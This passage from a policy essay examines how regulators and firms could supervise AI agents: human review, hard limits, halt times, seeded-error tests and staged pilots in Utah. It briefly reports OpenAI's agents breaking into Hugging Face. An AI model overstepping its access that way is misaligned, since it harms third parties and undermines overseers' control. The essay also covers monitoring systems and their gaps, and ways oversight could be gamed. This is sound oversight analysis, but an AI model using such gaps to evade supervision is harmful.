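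This resembles the British rules for testing trading algorithms more than a supervisor's licence, because the certificate applies to the software. Its main value is that it defines what the agent is allowed to do. If the bank has certified an agent only to read invoices, a request to pay one is out of scope, and a program can block it without anyone judging whether the payment is suspicious. The certificate could also give a human reviewer some of the information missing from the tests by Yang and colleagues, where automatic reviewers did badly because nobody had stated what the agent was allowed to do.

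But a certified agent can still make mistakes, such as attaching the wrong file to an email it has permission to send to auditors. The certificate can also become outdated. The FSB warns that outside suppliers may change the model behind a system without adequate notice, which would leave the bank running a different agent from the one it reviewed. The draft does not describe which tests banks use, who decides whether an agent passes, or how long the approval lasts.

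A supplier can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, after a third-party audit, which gives a bank some assurance about how the supplier is run. But the FSB notes that transparency tools of this kind are generally not tailored to finance, so a bank may not learn from them how to integrate an agent safely into its own systems.

### How the rules compare

The FSB asks firms to assess their reviewers, and none of the other texts requires a test of whether a human reviewer catches errors:

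| Text | Who reviews | Competence | Authority | How fast | How many reviewers | Is the reviewer's performance tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and 2018 guidelines | A person acting for the firm | Enough to change the decision | Power to change the decision | Usually one month to answer a request | Not set | No |
| UK 2025 Act | Anyone whose involvement is "meaningful" | Not defined | Not defined | Not set in the new provisions | Not set | No |
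| Consumer Credit Directive | The lender's staff, on request | Not defined | Review of the assessment and decision | Not set | Not set | No |
| US credit law | Nobody required | – | – | Generally 30 days to notify the applicant | – | – |
| AI Act, credit scoring | People assigned by the deployer | "Necessary" competence and training | Power to override and stop the system | Not set | Not set | No |
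| FINRA guidance on agents | Left to the firm | Existing licensing rules | Existing supervision rules | Not set | Not set | Suggests checks of the AI's output only |
| FSB draft | Staff, with monitoring by people who did not develop the system | Ability to intervene, and training for the role | Authority and incentive to intervene | Not set | Not set | Firms should assess it, for example by analysing patterns of approvals and overrides |

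The texts differ in legal force. A borrower can rely on the GDPR in court. The FSB's practices give the most specific advice about agents, but they are the least binding because a bank can decline to follow them.

### Why regulators leave out the numbers

Regulators have good reasons to avoid a universal staffing ratio or review time. The FSB wants to avoid being prescriptive, so it presents its practices as a menu for all types of financial institution, from global banks to small firms with a single low-risk use of AI. It also expects the practices to change with the technology. The AI Act ties oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context. One person can assist about 43 of Waymo's cars, while the company with 100 coding agents in the earlier example needed a reviewer for every four. A single legal limit would be too strict for Waymo or too lax for the company with coding agents.

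Reviewers and firms could also meet a fixed number without careful review. If the law required 60 seconds for each approval, a reviewer could leave the screen open for a minute and then click. A required detection rate would be harder to fake, but a firm could meet it by planting errors that anyone would notice.

Banks may in practice have to follow voluntary principles. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* describes the FSB's practices as ones that firms can consider adopting, but an examiner could still judge a bank's oversight against them. The examiner could then criticize the bank for falling short of "effective" oversight, even though no one had told it how many errors its reviewers had to catch. A bank that wanted to comply might spend its money on policies and committees, because those are easy to show an examiner.

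EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* raises a related problem, a gap behind what organisations attest to. EthicAI sells independent assessments of AI governance, so it benefits if regulators distrust firms' own statements. But the cases of Knight Capital and Fidelity support its concern, because senior executives at both signed certificates about processes while their firms' supervision had gaps.

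Examples of good practice can be more concrete than a principle without binding every firm to the same number. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) describes good and poor practice, drawing on the regulator's supervisory work and its programmes for testing AI with firms. But a firm can decide that its circumstances differ from the example.

The case against universal numbers is weaker as an argument against measurement. Lawmakers already set numbers where they want to be sure something happens. American lenders have 30 days to notify an applicant, European deployers must keep logs for six months, and trading alerts must appear within five seconds. These figures apply to notices, records and software, but EU airport rules also set a minimum detection rate for the people who screen baggage, even though bags and threats vary too. Airports, unlike banks, can draw on a shared library of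 fictional threats. Nobody has yet built an equivalent collection of realistic mistakes by financial agents, so a regulator would have no common test on which to base a minimum detection rate.

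## What should a supervision requirement for AI agents specify?

A supervision requirement for AI agents can draw on lessons from finance, but most of those lessons come from software simpler than an LLM agent, and some apply better than others.

### Which lessons carry over

A trading algorithm can send, change or cancel an order, and a firm can set its limits in dollars or shares. An agent with access to email, files and a bank account can do damage through a series of ordinary steps. Hard limits still work for anything a program can count, such as money paid, messages sent or customer records opened. But they can't stop a permitted email from going out with the wrong attachment, so catching an agent's possible mistakes depends more on human judgement than catching a trading algorithm's.

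Losses from agents' mistakes are also harder to measure than trading losses. Citigroup's trader found the mistake because a risk report showed the wrong position. No such report shows that an agent has sent a confidential spreadsheet to an outsider, and months may pass before anyone complains. A firm may therefore have little evidence of how well its supervisors work apart from seeded errors, so these matter more for agents than for trading.

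Agents also encounter situations that nobody has listed. Fidelity's reviewers compared applications with fixed criteria, which software does at least as well. In the credit studies, people helped most when they had information that the model lacked. A firm should therefore choose reviewers who have such information or can get it, for instance by phoning the person who gave the agent its task.

Some agents will be better at their work than the people who review it. A principal can check whether an applicant's income meets a threshold, but few reviewers could verify 3,000 lines of an agent's code in a few minutes. They may still be able to judge whether the agent had permission to change the system it changed and whether the firm could undo the change. The FSB notes that assessing an agent means considering whether its actions were appropriate as well as whether it achieved its goal. A human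 reviewer may be more useful for judging whether the actions were appropriate, and automatic tests or a specialist for checking whether the agent achieved its goal.

Agents are easier to supervise than trading algorithms in two ways. First, a reviewer can ask an agent for its reasons, whereas Knight's staff couldn't ask the router why it was buying shares. The agent's answer may be false, so it mainly helps the reviewer decide which records to check. Second, many agents can wait. Pausing a coding task for an hour usually just delays it by an hour, but a pause in trading may leave a firm with only half of a hedge in place. Requiring approval in advance is therefore more practical for many agents than for trading algorithms, provided the firm has enough reviewers.

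### Seven things to put in writing

A requirement could cover seven subjects in terms an inspector can check. The figures here are examples, and suitable values would depend on what the agent does.

| Subject | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Actions needing approval | The agent may not make an irreversible change, pay a new recipient or send client data outside the firm until an authorised person approves that specific action. |
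| Limits nobody can override | The firm's agents together may pay out no more than $50,000 a day. Nobody can raise the limit on the day it applies. |
| Time to halt | In at least 95 percent of unannounced drills, the agent's last action comes within ten minutes of the first sign of trouble in the firm's logs. |
| Load and cover | No reviewer receives more than 20 cases an hour. If too few reviewers are on duty, the system pauses agents. |
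| Power to refuse | A refusal takes effect at once. Only someone outside the business unit may reverse it, and refusals do not reduce a reviewer's pay or rating. |
| Information shown | The reviewer sees the user's original instruction, the exact action, the source of its data and whether the firm can undo it. |
| Tested accuracy | Tests show with 95 percent confidence that each reviewer catches more than 80 percent of seeded errors and wrongly stops less than 10 percent of sound cases. |

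### Approvals and hard limits

In its response to the FSB, EthicAI recommends classifying an agent's actions by whether the firm can undo them, and requiring approval or step-by-step execution for those it can't. A pilot in Utah shows how specific limits on an AI's actions can be. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules, allows the company Legion to renew psychiatric prescriptions with AI. The AI may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

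Each addition to the list takes reviewers' time, and a long list would bring back the stream of prompts that users of coding agents approve almost automatically. But a short list gives firms a reason to describe risky actions as safe. EthicAI warns of this incentive and recommends that someone independent challenge each risk classification before the agent goes into use. It also warns that an agent's use may drift from the scope the firm certified. A monthly comparison of the agent's logged actions with its permitted scope would reveal some of that drift.

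Hard limits proved useful in the trading cases. Citigroup's hard blocks cancelled $248 billion of the erroneous $444 billion basket. Such limits will sometimes block legitimate work. But if an agent can't pay a $60,000 invoice, an employee can pay it through the firm's ordinary controls, so a limit on agents disrupts less work than a limit on the whole business. A firm could get around a per-agent limit by running more agents, so the limit in the example applies to their combined payments.

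### How long a halt takes

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs across the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers the company's wider safeguards, including isolated test environments and monitoring.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring software tells Control Room which job to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the server checks whether it still has permission and refuses. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, occurs because the server temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it governs until it is working again. A failure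 therefore holds up work instead of leaving the models unsupervised, unlike the software bug that silently disabled Citigroup's checks in 2021.

The 35 seconds start only once someone, or the monitoring software, has decided to stop the job. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives targets for the earlier steps. The company introduced them in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't.

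Adding these targets to the 35-second halt gives a maximum of just over an hour:

30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds = 60 minutes 35 seconds

An agent that takes a step every 30 seconds would complete about 120 steps in that time, but only one during the 35-second halt. Making the halt instant would shorten the total by less than 1 percent. The total combines targets from August with a system announced in November, and the monitoring software can now pause some jobs without waiting for staff. Even so, a firm that advertised only the halt time would make its supervision sound much faster than it was.

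The instruction to pause unless staff can rule out a real problem may be more valuable than the 35 seconds. Knight had no comparable rule, and its staff tried to diagnose the fault while the losses grew. However, false alarms will interrupt useful work under such a rule. Monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20 percent of what the monitored models use.

A firm could technically meet a time limit by starting the clock late or by setting its alarms to go off less often. The table's wording starts the clock at the first sign of trouble in the logs, whether or not anyone noticed it. At Knight, that would have been the first "Power Peg disabled" email, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. The clock should stop at the agent's last action rather than the model's last output, because a program the agent has already started may keep running.

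### Workload, absence and the freedom to refuse

A cap of 20 cases an hour gives reviewers an average of three minutes per case. The company with 100 agents and 1,200 requests an hour would then need at least 60 reviewers, so it would probably try to reduce the number of requests first. It could also comply by combining ten actions into one "case". A draft law on medical AI in Utah has wording that would help prevent this. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reaches the patient.

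The requirement also has to cover absences, since Citigroup's alerts went to a substitute desk while the usual one was short of staff. Having agents pause automatically when reviewers are absent removes the temptation to ask the remaining reviewers to hurry. But if employees have forgotten how to do the agents' work, managers may find a pause too disruptive to accept. EthicAI suggests "AI-off" drills, in which staff carry out critical tasks without AI. These take up working time and may go badly, but they show whether the firm can manage while its agents are paused.

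Reviewers also need to be able to refuse approval without being penalized. EthicAI recommends keeping them independent of commercial targets and protecting them from adverse consequences when they disagree with the AI. The evidence that this matters is mostly indirect. In the emissions experiment, people accepted more wrong suggestions when flagging an error meant extra work, and Fidelity's quotas left little time for doubts.

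This protection means that some mistaken refusals will stand for longer. Managers could also accept every refusal but move reviewers who often refuse to worse shifts, or they could send a refused action to a more lenient reviewer. An inspector could look for the first by comparing the pay, ratings and shifts of reviewers who often refuse with their colleagues'. The inspector could detect the second only if the firm's log linked every submission of the same action. Fidelity's reviewers did not have to check for earlier applications when customers reapplied.

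### What the reviewer sees

The evidence for requiring better information is fairly direct. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers caught far more unsafe requests when they saw more of the facts, although each review took about twice as long. A firm could technically meet the requirement by attaching a 200-page log, so an inspector should check whether reviewers catch errors that are evident only from the agent's history.

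EthicAI goes further for critical decisions and recommends that reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. A loan officer, for example, would record a provisional decision and only then see the model's. This should make it harder to follow the software without thinking, though a hurried officer could enter "approve" every time and wait for the model to disagree. The software would also save less time, so firms are unlikely to accept this practice for routine cases.

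### How many seeded errors are enough

A short test can support a useful claim about a reviewer. Suppose a firm plants 14 errors and the reviewer catches them all. If the reviewer's true detection rate were 80 percent, the chance of a perfect score would be

0.8<sup>14</sup> ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percent, and it would be smaller still for a worse reviewer. The result therefore supports a detection rate above 80 percent at 95 percent confidence. Thirteen out of 13 would narrowly fail to do so, because the chance would be 5.5 percent.

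The calculation assumes that the planted errors are representative of real ones and that catching one does not affect the chance of catching the next. A firm that plants 14 wrong payment amounts does not learn whether the reviewer would notice a leaked file. If an agent can cause five different kinds of harm, the firm must plant 14 errors of each kind, or 70 in all, to support the same claim about every kind.

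A perfect score is also a harsh standard. Even a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors has only a 23 percent chance of catching 14 in a row. Longer tests can allow some misses and still support a detection rate above 80 percent:

| Planted errors | Misses allowed | Chance that a reviewer with a 90 percent detection rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 23% |
| 22 | 1 | 34% |
| 50 | 5 | 62% |
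| 100 | 13 | 88% |

Giving 25 reviewers 100 planted errors each would require 2,500 cases. At a minute per case, reviewing them would take about 42 hours in total, and writing realistic errors would probably take longer. A firm could spread the cases over a year, but a reviewer's performance may change during that time.

The test also needs sound cases to measure false alarms. If a reviewer approves 29 out of 29 sound cases, the result supports a false alarm rate below 10 percent. By the same arithmetic, a firm would need 59 successful halt drills in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets its deadline more than 95 percent of the time.

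Firms can easily cheat by repeating a test and reporting only the best score. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors has a 4.4 percent chance of catching every error in a 14-error test, but a 36 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten tests. Firms should therefore have to report every attempt. Firms could also plant obvious errors or warn reviewers when a test is coming, so someone outside the business unit should choose the errors and their timing.

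### Approving everything or screening first

A supervision requirement can combine these elements in different ways. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are equally harmful and the rest harmless. In the first design, a person must approve every action and recognises 15 percent of the harmful ones, close to the rate among Anthropic's 1,053 testers. In the second, an automatic screen refers 5 percent of all actions to a person, including 85 percent of the harmful ones. The person recognises 70 percent of the harmful actions referred and stops 95 percent of those recognised in time. All of these rates are assumptions.

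Approving everything: 1.0 × 0.15 = 0.15

Screening first: 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 0.57

| Assumed example | Approving everything | Screening first |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a person reviews | 10,000 | 500 |
| Harmful actions among them | 100 | 85 |
| Harmful actions stopped in time | 15 | About 57 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 85 | About 43 |
| Time per review, with 33 hours available | 12 seconds | 4 minutes |

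The second design prevents almost four times as much harm as the first, with a twentieth of the reviews. Of the 43 harmful actions that still go ahead, the screen doesn't refer 15 to the reviewer, the reviewer fails to recognise about 25 as harmful, and the reviewer stops about three too late. If the agent always waited for an answer, the reviewer would stop those three in time.

Most of the screened design's advantage depends on the reviewer getting much better at spotting harm. More time should help, as should the rise in the share of harmful actions in the queue from 1 percent to 17 percent. But in Yan's experiment, people who were spared the easy requests still blocked only 54 percent of unrequested actions. At that rate, the screened design would prevent 44 percent of the harm. If detection stayed at 15 percent, it would prevent only 12 percent, less than having the reviewer check every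 action.

A firm could also let the screen block all 500 actions without human review, which would stop 85 harmful actions but also 415 sound ones. Compared with that, adding a reviewer allows sound actions to go ahead but also lets about 28 harmful ones through. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 14 percent of the sound actions, 357 go ahead, or about 12 for each harmful one let through. That ratio may be good enough for drafts of routine emails but far too low for bank transfers.

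### The case against relying on automatic reviewers

A screen that catches 85 percent of harmful actions in one setting may do far worse in another. The automatic reviewers tested by Yang and colleagues caught between 7 and 46 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. With screens that weak, the second design would prevent about 5 to 31 percent of the harm. At the lower end, a firm would prevent more harm by having people review every action, even inattentively.

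The screen and the agent may also share weaknesses, especially if they run on similar models. An instruction that misleads the agent may also mislead the screen, and reviewers who see only the cases the screen refers would miss it. Coverage can have gaps as well. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which its models used tools.

Checking a random sample of the actions the screen lets through would rarely expose these failures. In the example, only 15 of those 9,500 actions are harmful, so a sample of 500 would contain fewer than one harmful action on average. The firm would learn more by planting harmful actions in the screen's input and counting how many reach a reviewer. It could then report the screen's referral rate and the reviewers' detection rate separately, to show which needs improvement.

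Screening may also change a decision's legal status. EthicAI cites March 2026 draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, under which human involvement is meaningful only if a person reviews every decision before it takes effect. If a British lender referred only 5 percent of its credit decisions to staff, the draft would treat the other 95 percent as solely automated and subject to the legal safeguards for such decisions.

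### Loosening supervision in stages

A regulator can require close supervision at first and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with acne treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes patients' first prescriptions under three stages of physician review. The pilot covers only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

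ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review each prescription, and both must approve it before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalates.

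Nolla needs written approval from the state to move to the next stage, and it must meet safety targets that include 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The state's contract with the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and incorporates the safety protocol. It does not prevent patients who are physically harmed from seeking legal remedies. The state's new medical pilots also have outside evaluators, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026).

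But agreement with physicians is a risky measure of the AI's safety, because inattentive physicians agree more often. If 10 percent of the prescriptions were wrong, and a physician recognised half of those and objected to no correct ones, the AI would reach 95 percent agreement and pass. A physician who approved everything would give it 100 percent. Two independent reviews make such an AI less likely to pass. If each physician independently recognised half of the errors, and an objection from either counted as disagreement, agreement would fall to 92.5 percent and the AI would fail.

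The adverse event target also has limits. Physicians approve every prescription during the first stage, so a lack of serious harm is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. If 500 patients then received prescriptions directly and none suffered serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6 percent, or about one patient in 170. That may be tolerable for mild acne creams, which are unlikely to cause serious harm, but not for riskier medicines. Legion has to meet stricter agreement targets of more than 98 percent on its first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000.

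An earlier Utah pilot by the company Doctronic, which lets AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, has drawn more opposition. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026), the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The board objected that the state had not consulted it, and warned that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen made a related objection in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), citing medical scholars who warn that human review in such pilots becomes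 "episodic rather than continuous".

Early results give some support to the state. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that, in comparisons with supervising clinicians' decisions, the incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". But these comparisons are unlikely to reveal the slow harm the board described, because a renewal can look correct when a clinician reviews it and still prolong an outdated treatment.

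Staged review would give better evidence if the state planted wrong prescriptions during the first stage and intercepted any that the physicians approved. The state would then know how many errors the physicians catch and could interpret their agreement with the AI. It could also set conditions for returning to an earlier stage. The FSB's draft suggests changing the form of oversight when performance measures reach preset levels, and a new version of the underlying model would be another good reason to start again.

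### Fixed numbers or flexible standards

Any of the example figures could prove too strict or too lax, and laws are slow to change. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can work with the relevant regulator to adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period. This lets the state try out figures on a few hundred acne patients before writing any into permanent law.

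Another option is to let each firm argue that its own arrangements are safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced training runs continues. OpenAI hopes this documentation will develop into safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case can address an agent that no general rule anticipated. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in other industries, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

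Flexible standards also require more expertise. An inspector can check a ten-minute limit with a log and a clock, but must understand the agent to judge a 100-page argument about it. EthicAI observes that few people can judge whether such evidence is sufficient and that smaller firms may be unable to hire them. Those firms might prefer a fixed number, even an imperfect one.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by prescribing what firms must measure and how, while letting each firm propose its own targets, which it would have to justify in advance and then meet. The FSB also generally prefers performance thresholds that a firm sets before it sees the results. A company whose agent sorts receipts might reasonably propose checking a sample each month and a one-day limit for halting the agent. If the agent paid suppliers, the company would have to show how much money could leave in that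 time.
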